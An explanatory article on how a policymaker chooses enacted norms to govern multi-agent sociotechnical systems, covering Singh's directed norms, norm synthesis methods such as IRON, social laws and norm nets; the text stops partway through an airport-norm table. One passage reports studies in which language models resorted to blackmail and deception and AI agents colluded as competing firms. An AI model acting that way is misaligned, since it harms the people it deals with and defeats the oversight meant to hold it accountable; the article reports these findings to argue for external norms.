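# Normative Sociotechnical Systems: How a Policymaker Selects Norms to Constrain the Behaviour of Agents

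## What governing agents through enacted norms means

A normative sociotechnical system is a society of people, organisations and software whose members act under norms, which are rules they can obey or break. The idea comes from research on multi-agent systems (MAS), the branch of computer science that studies many interacting agents, and it applies as readily to a country or a hospital as to an online marketplace. The policymaker is whoever chooses the norms, such as a legislature, the owner of a platform or the designer of a software system. The policymaker sets these rules and expects members to change their behaviour in response, but does not alter how they reason.

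*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) uses passport control at an international airport as its example. The border authority is considering five rules: let all passengers cross freely, require all of them to register their passports, or require a form with passport details from all passengers, from locals only, or from visitors only. The authority controls the rules, but it cannot see into passengers' minds or redesign them. Some of the rules exclude others, because a passenger cannot both walk straight through and stop to register.

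### Agents, norms and values

Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, reserve the term sociotechnical system for dealings between socially autonomous parties, such as people and organisations, that pass through computers or other technical means. Many people use the term more broadly, for anything in which a human uses a computer. Agents are the participants whose behaviour the norms address, and they can be people or programs. A software agent normally acts for a principal, the person or organisation responsible for what it does. Noriega and colleagues compare the principal to a business owner whose accountant prepares a government filing. The owner bears the consequences of a bad filing, unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy.

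Researchers have never agreed on what a norm is, and Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, who review definitions from law, sociology and computer science in a chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), conclude that full consensus is impossible. Policymakers can work with a simple definition. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues write a norm as θ(ρ, ac), where ρ is the addressee, ac is an action, and θ is one of three operators from deontic logic, the logic of duty. An obligation requires the action, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission leaves the agent free to perform it. In this notation, the airport rule for foreigners is Obligation(visitors, fulfil_form).

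*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia et al., 2023) uses a slightly different form, ⟨φ, θ(a)⟩, which does not specify an addressee. Here φ is a set of conditions that must hold for the action a to be possible. In the paper's running example, agents come across litter on their way somewhere, and the norm ⟨{garbage_in_front}, Obl(clean)⟩ obliges any agent with litter in its path to clean it up.

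Both notations express prescriptive norms, the term Chopra and Singh (2018) use in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* for statements of what agents ought to do. A descriptive norm records what agents normally do. For example, speeding is the descriptive norm on a road where most drivers speed, even though the prescriptive norm is to keep to the limit.

To enact a norm is to put it in force. Some norms need no enactment because they emerge from repeated interactions and mutual expectations. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) contrasts these emergent norms with explicit norms imposed from outside, and warns that without oversight emergent norms can become entrenched or exclude members who do not conform. With enactment, the policymaker chooses which norms to put in force from a set of candidates. Any subset of the candidates is a norm system. Five candidates at the airport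 yield 32 norm systems, counting the empty one, and most of those contain norms that conflict with or duplicate each other.

A value is a standard, such as safety or equality, by which people judge actions or states of their society good or bad. Values are more abstract than norms. Civility, for example, has no addressee and no triggering circumstance. Values still bear on actions, and through them on norms. In the litter example, civility favours cleaning up and timeliness counts somewhat against it, so an obligation to clean promotes civility and demotes timeliness.

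### Gates and ticket inspectors

A railway can deal with fare-dodging by fitting a gate that opens only for a valid ticket, or it can leave the platform open and send inspectors through the train to fine people without tickets. The gate is an example of regimentation, which makes a violation impossible. The fine is a sanction, a consequence that someone imposes on an agent for violating a norm (rewards for obeying are sanctions too). Noriega and colleagues credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with drawing the underlying distinction for computer systems, and they argue that a constraint agents cannot break is more like the conservation of energy than a norm. The course slides *Norms and Organizations* (Singh, 2025) also give "Must be violable!" as a requirement on any norm.

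In practice the distinction is less clear. Balke and colleagues observe that a traveller could break through the station barrier, so even the gate only prevents most violations. They also point out that a barrier can stop a forbidden act but can't make an autonomous agent perform a required one. Buyers, for example, pay because the seller will otherwise keep the goods or refuse to deal with them again, and a buyer who doesn't mind either consequence may not pay.

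How much a policymaker can regiment depends on how much of the society runs on systems the policymaker controls. Noriega and colleagues illustrate the limit with a bank, which can program its computers to prevent overdrafts but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than the account holds. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, describes three ways an online auction house can deal with forbidden bids. The auction house can block a forbidden bid from reaching the system, bar the bidder from later auctions, or change the definition of a valid bid so that the forbidden one arrives but has no effect.

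When everything happens on a platform, norm violations are easy to block, which *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats as a temptation. The paper argues that taking away people's ability to break norms can infringe their basic rights and make a society less safe. In one case, a driverless taxi exceeds a 50 km/h limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. A hard limiter in the car would prevent the violation, but the passenger would reach help later. A speed limit backed by fines allows the exception, since the authority can waive the fine afterwards.

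### The 2023 statement and its debt to Singh

Serramia and co-authors advocate constraining individuals' behaviour by selecting which norms to enact in a society, and they want those norms to align with values. They take the perspective of a policymaker or system designer, who supplies the candidate norms and a value system, meaning a set of values ranked by importance. The method returns the norm system that best promotes those values among all the norm systems without clashes or redundancies. Neither input describes how the society's members deliberate. Serramia and co-authors state that their work supports the system's designer and leaves the decisions of individual agents to other research.

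They take this stance from Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh considers the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $400 million project planned to run for thirty years, in which laboratories, teachers and members of the public share gliders, buoys and data that belong to many owners. Nobody in such a system can write a decision procedure for every participant. Singh argues that the system can instead have a set of norms that serve as its "rules of encounter". The phrase comes from the title of a 1994 book on automated negotiation by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin. According to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), they chose it because they set out to design the rules and not the negotiators.

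Serramia and co-authors keep this separation between rules and reasoners but drop much of the rest of Singh's account. Singh describes governance as something participants do among themselves as peers, and he contrasts it with top-down management. In a 2015 abstract of the same work, he calls a sociotechnical system a "microsociety" and again has its participants administer it. A policymaker who picks the norms for everybody else looks more like the manager in that contrast. Singh also models norms as directed relationships between parties in an organisation, whereas the 2023 paper uses conditions, operators and an optimisation problem. "Normative sociotechnical systems" is therefore best read as a label for a viewpoint rather than one fixed formalism. On that viewpoint, one designs the norms and leaves the agents' reasoning alone.

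The viewpoint also predates both papers. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between AI agents that act as competing firms, traces it to the "social laws" of Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz. In 1995, they proposed that a designer impose constraints on a society of agents to prevent coordination failures while each agent keeps its local autonomy.

### Norms outside the agent, values inside it

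An alternative to enacted norms is to build good behaviour into each agent. *Governing Governance* (2017) calls this bottom-up control, in which programmers coordinate the whole system by programming every member to be cooperative. A newer version uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *HAVA* (Varys, 2025) monitors how well a learning agent complies with written norms, such as laws and safety rules, and with unwritten social norms. It summarises this compliance as a single number, the agent's reputation, and uses it to weight the agent's rewards, so an agent that has behaved badly gets a smaller reward for doing its task well. In two experiments, one of them a traffic problem, the method found policies in line with the intended values, and combining written and unwritten norms worked better than using either alone.

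Another approach that works inside the agent is to have it reason morally, comparing its options and picking the most ethical. Chopra and Singh call this ethics in the small and criticise it. They argue that no agent can compute all the consequences of an action, and that centuries of moral philosophy have not produced a principle that settles every case. They prefer to ask whether the surrounding society is ethical. Their example is Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, who steals bread to feed his sister's family. Both stealing and letting the family starve are wrong, and Chopra and Singh blame the society that left him only those two choices. No improvement to Valjean himself would have corrected that fault. One can accept this and still want agents with good judgement, because norms do not cover every situation.

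The main argument for working from outside is that a policymaker often has no access to the agents' internals. Varys could weight the rewards because Varys controlled the training, but a marketplace owner has no such control over the software that other firms send to trade there. Artikis and colleagues call a society open when the internal architecture of its members is not public, the members may not share a goal, and nobody can predict their interactions. They therefore write their specifications only in terms of behaviour that an outsider can observe. Current AI agents fit this description well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns organisations that send agents into open environments not to assume that a counterparty's incentives are benign, that they know whom it acts for, or even that it is an AI agent.

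A different argument holds even for someone who does have access. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, contend that training values into language models cannot guarantee good conduct once the models act as agents. They cite simulations in which leading models resorted to blackmail and deception while acknowledging that this broke policy, and market experiments in which agents colluded without being instructed to. The simulations show that instructions can fail under pressure, but not that training must fail. The collusion result is the better argument for norms. Each agent faithfully pursued its assigned goal and the harm arose from their interaction, so an audit of any one agent might have found nothing to correct. To complement training, Pierucci and colleagues propose explicit norms, monitoring, rewards and sanctions while the agents run. Singh also prefers agents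 that respect the applicable norms where possible, but he does not assume that agents will respect them.

### What it costs to govern from outside

A policymaker who does not change how agents reason must accept what they decide. Members of an open society may break a norm by accident or because breaking it serves their goals. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat this as a separate problem in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. After specifying the norms, the designer must still ensure that agents comply, and must decide what to regiment and how heavily to punish. Sanctions work only on agents who care about them. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a driverless car that always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants to show the world that fines are no obstacle to the rich.

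Full compliance would not be enough either, because the norms may be badly chosen. In a transport system that Chopra and Singh sketch, a car manufacturer could listen to passengers' conversations and use them to target advertisements. This would violate no norm in the system, but it would conflict with privacy, one of the values the norms were meant to promote. Slavkovik and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which a social media rule against explicit images also prohibits pictures that promote breast self-examination. Activists post the pictures anyway and accept being banned. The platform can learn from their disobedience that its rule is too broad, which it could not do if a filter blocked every such image.

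The approach also presupposes a policymaker with some authority over everyone involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes open environments as places where the two sides cannot assume a shared governance framework, so there may be nobody who can enact a norm that binds both. Noriega and colleagues add that regulation is useful in practice only if the activity recurs, others can perceive what the agents do, and an organisation backs the rules. Serramia and co-authors concede that their method suits settings where designers have full control. Where norms emerge by themselves, it can only measure how well those norms match the values.

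The policymaker first describes the society's members, their roles, and what they owe one another. The next steps are to identify candidate norms and the relations between them, select a set that fits the budget, and score norms by the values they promote. Scoring requires deciding whose values count and who may enact norms. The policymaker must then set fines, rates and other levels, check that agents will comply, arrange enforcement, and monitor and revise the norms once they are in force.

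## Describe the society: members, roles and directed norms

Before choosing norms, a policymaker needs to describe the society's members and what they owe one another. Singh built a detailed model of this kind for the Ocean Observatories Initiative. He expected the system to have thousands of stakeholders, tens of thousands of physical devices and perhaps millions of datasets, most of which the Initiative would not own. Administrators in such projects usually settle the terms of sharing "by phone call", which works for a few instruments but not at that scale. Singh also expected nearly all the original technology to become obsolete within the project's thirty years, so the description could not depend on any particular software.

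### Principals, organisations and roles

The model's basic unit is the principal, which makes its own decisions and has a software agent to represent it in the system. The agent has no autonomy from its own principal, but everyone else must treat it as autonomous because they do not control it. An organisation is also a principal, so it can join another organisation. For example, a laboratory can have researchers as members and also belong to the Initiative.

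Principals join an organisation by taking on a role in it. Every role has qualifications that determine who may take it, privileges that the holder gains, and liabilities, which are what others can demand of the holder in return. Singh, Arrott and colleagues, in *The Uses of Norms*, give the example of a PhD committee. A professor needs a university identity to join. Members may read the student's lab notebook and decide whether the student passes, and they must attend the defence.

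An organisation also has a role within itself, which Singh calls "self". In this role it admits and ejects members, hears their complaints and rules on disputes. It can also have duties to them. For example, a researcher who joins the Initiative accepts its rules, but can expect it to keep his private information safe.

### Five types of norm

Each of Singh's norms has five parts. The subject is the principal on whom the norm focuses, and the object is the other principal in the relationship. The context is the organisation in which the norm arises. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the action or result the norm concerns. Singh writes a commitment as C(d, c, o, p, q), meaning that within organisation o, debtor d commits to creditor c to bring about q if p holds.

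| Type | Example | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A borrower promises an owner to return an instrument within an hour of a request | The condition holds, but the promised result does not follow |
| Authorisation | An owner permits a colleague to use an instrument between 7 and 9 p.m. | The colleague uses it when the condition does not hold |
| Prohibition | An owner forbids a borrower to change an instrument's firmware | The condition holds and the borrower does it anyway |
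| Sanction | An owner will give a poor rating to a borrower who changes the firmware | None: if the punishment does not follow, the norm ends neither satisfied nor violated |
| Power | An organisation enables an owner to add her instrument to a shared pool by declaring it | The condition holds, but the owner's attempt fails |

Because norms have a direction, a norm such as the borrower's promise is a liability for one party (the borrower) and a privilege for the other (the owner). The owner can release the borrower from the promise if she no longer cares, but he risks a violation if he cancels it himself. A norm can also refer to another norm. The formula C(o, c, OOI, vio(C(d, c, o, p, q)), r) means that if the debtor (d) breaks the promise, the organisation (o) owes the creditor (c) compensation r within the wider Initiative (OOI).

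Singh distinguishes power, the least familiar type of norm, from authorisation. A system administrator has the power to admit people to the Initiative by creating accounts, but the rules prohibit her from doing so without the membership department's approval. If she creates an account anyway, the new member is still admitted, though the Initiative may later revoke the account and sanction her. A power can also be a burden. Someone whose email to a website counts as publishing a report could accidentally break a publication ban, while a colleague without that power could not.

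### An oil spill and a premature announcement

In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher's instrument is used for science and teaching only 40% of the time. She joins a community of enthusiasts as an owner and offers them the spare capacity, but withholds functions that a novice could use to damage the instrument. Members owe the community a duty not to share its resources with outsiders, and the community can eject anyone who does.

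After an oil spill, the owner of an instrument receives many requests for it from researchers and enthusiasts. She decides to put researchers first and withdraws the instrument from the enthusiasts, but leaves them a stream of its data. Her role authorises her to withdraw an instrument only when nobody is using it, so she can refuse new requests at once but must let current sessions finish. The enthusiasts have no grounds to complain about her preference for researchers, because no norm required her to treat everyone equally. They would have grounds to complain if she cut off a session in progress, although the software should block that.

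Complaints follow the structure of the organisations. Suppose that laboratories at Monterey and Chesapeake Bay form a joint organisation to share equipment, and that Ryzard, a Monterey user, misuses an instrument belonging to Bejan at Chesapeake. Bejan can seek a sanction without having authority over Ryzard by complaining to the Chesapeake organisation, which forwards the complaint through the joint organisation to Monterey. Monterey may then sanction Ryzard, and if it does nothing, the joint organisation may eject Monterey.

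In a third scenario, a researcher discovers a severe algae bloom hidden beneath the surface of the bay and tells the press, although the terms of the collaboration forbid publishing results unilaterally. This is a violation whatever the motive, but the organisation absolves the researcher during the sanctioning process because the announcement protected public health and safety. The organisation changes only how it applies the sanction and leaves the prohibition as it was.

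Singh contrasts this with collaborators who find that the ban stops them from delivering data to their research sponsors. They amend the ban itself, so later deliveries are not violations. An excuse after the fact suits rare emergencies, but a researcher deciding whether to speak has little assurance of being excused. If blooms recur, it is safer to write an exception into the norm.

### Public norms and private policies

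Norms leave some decisions to participants. The owner's decision to favour researchers after the spill came from what Singh calls a policy, a participant's private way of deciding how to act given the norms. Norms are public and concern interactions, and Singh does not seek to restrict private behaviour that affects no one else. When a commitment's condition holds, the software agent consults its policies to fill in the details the norm leaves open, then attempts the required action.

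This separation lets independent owners use different software and change it without renegotiating the norms. It also lets outsiders check compliance, since, as Noriega and colleagues point out, they can judge it from the messages that agents send and receive, without inspecting the agents' design.

Singh expects violations because participants also act outside the system. The Initiative cannot stop a borrower who has an instrument on his bench from changing its firmware, or a reader from posting data on another website. Singh therefore has the software block unauthorised actions inside the system, uses prohibitions for conduct outside it, and attaches a sanction to every prohibition. He asks for coherence rather than perfect compliance. Coherence is a relaxed notion of correctness under which participants can restore a good state after a violation, as when a borrower replaces a damaged instrument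 or a researcher publishes a retraction. Noriega and colleagues add that one norm can compensate for the violation of another, but this chain of norms eventually ends, and the surrounding organisation must handle whatever remains unresolved.

Most of the evidence for the model is that it can express such cases. Singh evaluates it by working through six changes of circumstance, including the oil spill and the algae bloom, and does not measure how well it governs real oceanographers. Singh and colleagues had built a prototype agent, but the Initiative was only starting to introduce normative concepts into its software development. Singh says that how a neutral party should settle disputes between peers still needs to be formalised.

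### Judging the whole society

A society can turn out badly even when its members follow all its norms, so Chopra and Singh add stakeholders' values and outcomes (the events that have occurred) to the model. In their driverless transport system, norms connect owners, manufacturers, road authorities and a regulator. To promote safety, the manufacturer commits to the regulator to install a device that disables any car driven for more than an hour without certification. The regulator empowers the owner to override the device by declaring an emergency.

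Chopra and Singh call a sociotechnical system ethical at a given moment, with respect to a chosen set of values, if and only if its outcomes at that moment align with those values. Good norms are therefore not enough, and a system can become unethical as its values or outcomes change. A system can also be judged by another society's values, so two societies may each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. The definition does not specify whose values should prevail or how to measure alignment, so at this stage the policymaker can ask whether each outcome aligns with the values but cannot score it.

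Chopra and Singh divide governance into design, enactment and adaptation to keep norms, values and outcomes aligned. During design, stakeholders ask whether the norms satisfy everyone's values and whether they have left anyone out. Enactment concerns whether participants behaved as expected, for example whether a garage applied a manufacturer's software update. Adaptation uses the results to revise the norms.

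### Accountability

Someone must be answerable for outcomes as well as for violations. Chopra and Singh treat accountability as a relationship in which one party has the standing to expect certain conduct from another and to call on it to explain itself. They distinguish accountability from the ability to trace an action. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for a loss of privacy even if nobody can trace the attacker who caused it.

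They also distinguish accountability from paying a penalty. In their example, a nurse may not give a patient a controlled drug without a physician's prescription, and would lose a bonus for doing so. If accountability meant only losing the bonus, the nurse could give it up and owe no explanation. But even if the patient is flat-lining and the nurse knows that nobody will punish a quick injection, the nurse still has to account for it, and might be praised.

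Chopra and Singh apply the same idea to a mortgage algorithm, a case from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The algorithm uses no racial criterion, yet it rejects creditworthy black applicants. A regulator calls the lender to account, finds that it neither broke the fair-lending norms nor acted negligently, and absolves it. The regulator can still change the norms to close the loophole and require lenders to monitor their outcomes and report every quarter. The lender must then alter its algorithm or risk violating the new norms. Because the lender is accountable, the regulator can question it and impose new norms on it even though it was not to blame.

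Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, agree that norms matter for accountability but argue that they do not capture all of it. Drawing on public administration research, they describe a process in which one party gives an account, the other questions it, and a judgment follows. The judgment may be a punishment, or it may require someone to correct the error, compensate the victim or prevent a repetition.

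Their fictional example is an earthquake relief mission. A supply robot makes way for a casualty-rescue robot, meets an uncharted obstacle on its new route and arrives hours late. When the human operator asks why it did not request a fresh aerial map, the robot says that its map was two hours old and cites a norm that allows such requests only when the map is at least a day old. The operator cuts the threshold to one hour for earthquakes and postpones the drones' maintenance so that they can map more often. Several drones later fail for lack of maintenance. A supervisor then calls the operator to account and introduces a norm that requires consulting a technician before reducing maintenance. The operator could have learned from a log that the robot was late, but learned by questioning it that it had followed a bad norm. The drone failures show why the person who changes the norms must also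 be accountable to somebody.

### Consent to roles and actions

In Singh's original model, a principal accepts a set of norms by adopting a role. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) examines what makes such acceptance valid. The person must communicate consent freely, understand what they are agreeing to, and be mentally fit to decide. The other party must not mislead or dominate them, and the consent must satisfy any statutory conditions, such as a minimum age. Clicking "accept" on non-negotiable software terms often fails these tests, because users cannot work out how a company will combine and share their data.

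Singh also discusses Hanna Pitkin's criticism of John Locke, who based the authority of government on consent but counted merely living in a country as tacit consent. On that view, people live under the same laws whether or not they actually consent, so their consent makes little difference. A policymaker should be cautious about inferring agreement from membership when people have no realistic way to leave.

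Consent also matters for people outside the main relationship. Before Alice's software agent posts a photograph of her with her friends, it must obtain their consent as well as hers. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea in a model that tracks consent as it changes over successive interactions, and uses the model to detect violations of autonomy on the web.

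Delegation makes consent harder to track. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers robot teams in which a person's consent passes through several machines before one of them physically acts, and proposes checking consent while the robots run. Software agents can also accept terms of service from one another on behalf of people. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) observes that existing authentication shows who may call a service but not under what conditions, and proposes a permanent record of the terms, the agent's consent and its later adherence to them. This record shows that the agent accepted the terms, but on its own it cannot show that the human principal knew what the software had agreed to.

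### What to write down before choosing norms

The members of Singh's model are peers with no superior, and Singh sets aside whether norms come from legislation or custom. The model can still include the policymaker that Serramia and colleagues add, because an organisation may hold a referendum or give a designated role the power to decide on its behalf. The policymaker is then a member with the power to change norms, and the society can limit that power as it limits the administrator's power to create accounts. Whether one party should have that power is a separate question.

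Serramia and colleagues' simpler notation makes norms easier to compare but leaves out their direction. For example, the obligation to clean up litter does not specify to whom an agent owes the cleaning, so a reader cannot tell who may complain about a dirty path. A policymaker who calculates with the simpler notation should therefore also keep a directed version of each norm.

That fuller description begins with the principals, including the person or organisation behind each software agent, and the organisations they belong to. It then gives the qualifications, privileges and liabilities of each role. Every norm needs a subject, an object, a context and conditions, and members need to know where to take a complaint. Singh adds that no norm should prohibit a member from doing what that member has committed to do, and that whoever applies a sanction must have both the power and the authorisation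 to do so.

When a society lacks a role, the people who would have filled it have no way to be heard. In the earthquake mission, the maintenance technician had no say under any norm until drones had stopped working. Similarly, if the photo-sharing app has a role only for the person who posts a picture, Alice's friends bear the consequences but have no grounds to complain, because no norm has them as its object.

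A missing accountable party is harder to fix later. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the "problem of many hands" among AI agents, in which so many agents contribute to a decision that nobody can trace responsibility to any one of them. Singapore's framework for such agents, launched in January 2026, addresses this by keeping organisations legally accountable for what their agents do. That works only if others can tell which organisation is responsible for each agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) attributes to Kolt a proposal to give agents identifiers and log their actions. If the regulator had not known which lender was behind the mortgage algorithm, it could still have counted the rejected applicants, but it would have had nobody to question or bind to the new reporting norm.

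## Assemble the candidate norms and record how they relate

Once the society has been described, the policymaker needs norms to choose from, and many of these come from people. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues cite Reykjavik, Barcelona and Madrid as cities that let residents take part in policymaking online. In 2017, Madrid's portal held more than two thousand local proposals. A proposal may not be written as a norm, so somebody may have to work out who must do what. For example, a wish for quieter nights might become a prohibition on bars serving customers outdoors after midnight.

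Recording exceptions takes more work. A speed limit may be suspended for an ambulance but apply again when the ambulance is not on a call. Alcaraz observes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) that people who need explicit norms often have to write them by hand, and that finding the reasons that suspend or reinstate a norm can be harder still. The paper proposes an algorithm that extracts these reasons automatically.

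Other algorithms generate norms from a complete model of the society, from conflicts observed while it runs, or from records of past behaviour.

### Social laws designed in advance

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) starts from a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single person could program them all, and robots without shared rules might have to negotiate at every step. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation.

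A law can also be too strict. A ban on all movement would prevent collisions, but no robot would get anywhere. Shoham and Tennenholtz study this trade-off on a grid of n rows and n columns. Their first traffic law makes every robot follow a fixed loop through the whole grid. The robots never collide, even if they have no sensors, but a robot heading for a neighbouring point may have to travel through the entire grid, which takes on the order of n² steps.

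A more flexible law adds a coarser grid of one-way lanes on top of the first, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes how to move inside each block. It requires robots that can sense their immediate neighbours and a grid that is large relative to the number of robots. A trip that takes n steps on an empty grid then takes at most about 3n steps. Each robot still decides where to go and in what order.

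In the general version, a constraint is a pair (a, φ) that forbids action a in any state where condition φ holds. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. The designer supplies the possible states, the actions and their effects under different laws, and picks out some "focal" states between which agents must always be able to move. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that takes it from one to the other whatever the other agents do within the law. The output is a useful law or the answer that none exists. Each added constraint makes other agents more predictable but leaves every agent with fewer legal actions.

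Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check whether a proposed law works, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of states. The problem is hard because constraints interact. Forbidding an action may make one step of a plan reliable but remove the only action that works at another step.

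This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the designer solves the problem only once, before the society starts. Shoham and Tennenholtz also give a fast method for agents whose state divides into a few components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, provided that only a few laws affect each component. When several useful laws exist, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) propose choosing among them by minimality and simplicity.

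The method assumes that every agent obeys the law and that the designer knows all the states and actions in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge both assumptions, but a designer cannot rely on either in an open society.

Their laws are also static, so an action that is forbidden in a given state is forbidden every time that state recurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, give a simple case in which no static norm system works. A producer makes one item at a time, and two consumers keep asking for it. If a norm forbids serving one of the consumers when both are waiting, that consumer may never get anything. Without a norm, the producer may still ignore one of them forever. The solution is a dynamic norm system that keeps track of whose turn it is.

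Dynamic norms are harder to find. Huang and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any method will need exponential time on the hardest cases. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues study objectives written in a richer logic of strategies, for which the computation can take even longer.

### Norms generated from conflicts

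In *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues present IRON, a program that needs no complete model and does not assume that every agent will obey. The designer gives it a way to recognise conflicts such as collisions, a grammar for writing norms, a test of when a norm applies to an agent, and thresholds for how well norms must perform.

IRON can start with no norms. It monitors the society and, when it detects a conflict, compares the situation with the one just before it. It then creates a norm intended to prevent the conflict from recurring, such as requiring a car to stop when it detects another approaching from its left. It scores the norms in force, drops or merges some of them, sends the new set to the agents, and repeats the process.

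Each norm has two scores. Effectiveness measures how often agents who obey the norm avoid a conflict, and necessity measures how often agents who break it run into one. IRON updates the effectiveness μ of a norm n at time t by the rule

μ(n, t) = (1 − α) · μ(n, t − 1) + α · r(n, t),

where r is the score from the latest evidence and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much that evidence counts. In the traffic experiment, a collision after obeying a norm weighs five times as much as a safe outcome. If cars obey a norm ten times and collide once, r is therefore 9/(9 + 5), or about 0.64, instead of 0.9.

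Necessity follows the same rule but uses violations, so IRON can tell whether a norm is needed only because some agents break it.

The experiment simulates a busy road junction. Each car sees the three cells to its left, front and right, and the grammar allows six descriptions of each cell, which gives 216 possible norms and 2²¹⁶ (more than 10⁶⁵) possible norm systems. In a typical run, in which cars broke the norms 30% of the time, IRON created 16 norms, tried 20 norm systems and settled on one with four norms. Cars that followed those four norms did not collide.

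They also crossed the grid in 27 time steps on average, compared with 46 under simulated traffic lights and 19 if no car ever had to stop. The comparison with traffic lights somewhat overstates IRON's advantage, because the simulated lights let only one lane move at a time.

One of the four norms obliges a car to stop when the car in front is heading the same way. Its necessity was only 0.33 because ignoring it rarely caused a crash. Morales and colleagues call such norms preventive, and agents must follow them to eliminate all collisions. A policymaker who removed every norm that people often break without harm would remove this one.

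IRON found a stable norm system in every run when cars broke the norms at most half the time, and found none when violations exceeded 80%. A hundred runs at the same violation rate produced about twenty different norm systems, so IRON's output is one workable set of norms among several. A policymaker could pool the norms from many runs as candidates. IRON also creates a norm only after a conflict has happened, which is a minor limitation in a simulator but a serious one on a real road.

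### Merging specific norms into general ones

A program that reacts to individual conflicts produces many narrow norms. *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* (Morales, 2015) describes how one such program, IRON, merges them. If IRON has created separate norms to give way to ambulances, police cars and fire engines, and the designer's taxonomy classes all three as emergency vehicles, it can replace them with a single norm to give way to emergency vehicles. It does so only after it has created each specific norm and found that each performs well, so the general norm never appears if no conflict involves a fire engine.

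IRON keeps the specific norms in case it has to undo a merger. In Morales's example, a general norm to give way to any vehicle from the left replaces separate norms for emergency vehicles, cars and bicycles. The evidence then shows that giving way to bicycles does not prevent collisions, so IRON splits the general norm, discards the norm for bicycles, and keeps those for emergency vehicles and cars.

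Morales also developed SIMON, which generalises more optimistically, without requiring all the specific norms first, and LION, which is designed to preserve as much of the agents' freedom as possible.

In a simulated online community, Morales's programs also treat users' complaints about content as conflicts and create a norm when enough users agree that one is needed. The norms then reflect the views of those who complain, so they could prohibit posts by a group that many users dislike.

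### Norms generated from records

A policymaker may have only records of what happened in a society, without a model of the society or a program watching it. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) study how to derive norms from such records. They point out that an objective often cannot serve as a norm. For example, a road authority wants no collisions, but drivers do not directly control whether they collide. They do control their speed, so if the records show that collisions always happen at very high speed, the authority can prohibit such speeds instead.

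The input is a set of traces, each a sequence of states that the society passed through, labelled by whether the objective was met. The output is a norm with a condition, a required or forbidden state, and a deadline. For example, a driver who enters a school zone (the condition) must not exceed 30 km/h (the forbidden state) before leaving the zone (the deadline). The traces that violate the norm must be exactly those in which the objective was not met.

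Sometimes no such norm exists. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a good trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) and a bad trace (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃). The only difference is that the bad trace stays in the first state one step longer, and norms of this form cannot specify a number of steps. The policymaker would have to describe the states in more detail, perhaps by recording how long each one lasts.

When a norm does exist, finding it is again NP-complete. The task is to choose three sets of states, one each for the condition, the forbidden or required state, and the deadline. Checking any one choice against the records is quick, but with only 20 distinct states there are 2⁶⁰ possible choices, or about a billion billion. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove the same result for prohibitions, obligations, sets of norms of limited size, and finding the smallest change that repairs an existing norm.

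Requiring an exact fit is a practical weakness, because a single mislabelled trace may rule out every norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave norms that tolerate some errors to future work. A norm that fits past traces may also fail once it is in force. For example, if fast drivers crash because they are reckless, a speed limit may slow them down without making them careful. The method is therefore better suited to suggesting candidates than to deciding which norms to enact.

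### The norm net

Candidates from residents, officials and algorithms will overlap and clash. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues record this in a norm net, a pair ⟨N, R⟩ in which N is the set of candidates and R contains three relations between them:

- **Exclusivity:** the two norms are incompatible, so a society cannot have both.
- **Generalisation:** one norm covers everything the other does and more. A norm's ancestors are all the norms above it in a chain of generalisations.
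- **Substitutability:** the two norms are interchangeable. If a first norm can replace a second and the second can replace a third, the first can also replace the third.

Two norms can have at most one of these relations. A norm system is conflict-free if it contains no exclusive pair. It is non-redundant if it never includes both a norm and one of that norm's ancestors, and no two of its norms can replace each other. A norm system that is both conflict-free and non-redundant is sound.

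Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues record these relations for the five airport norms:

| Norm | Rule | Exclusive with | Substitutable with | Generalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | Permission(all_passengers, cross_border) | n₂, n₃ | none | none |
| n₂ | Obligation(all_passengers, register_passport) | n₁ | n₃ | none |
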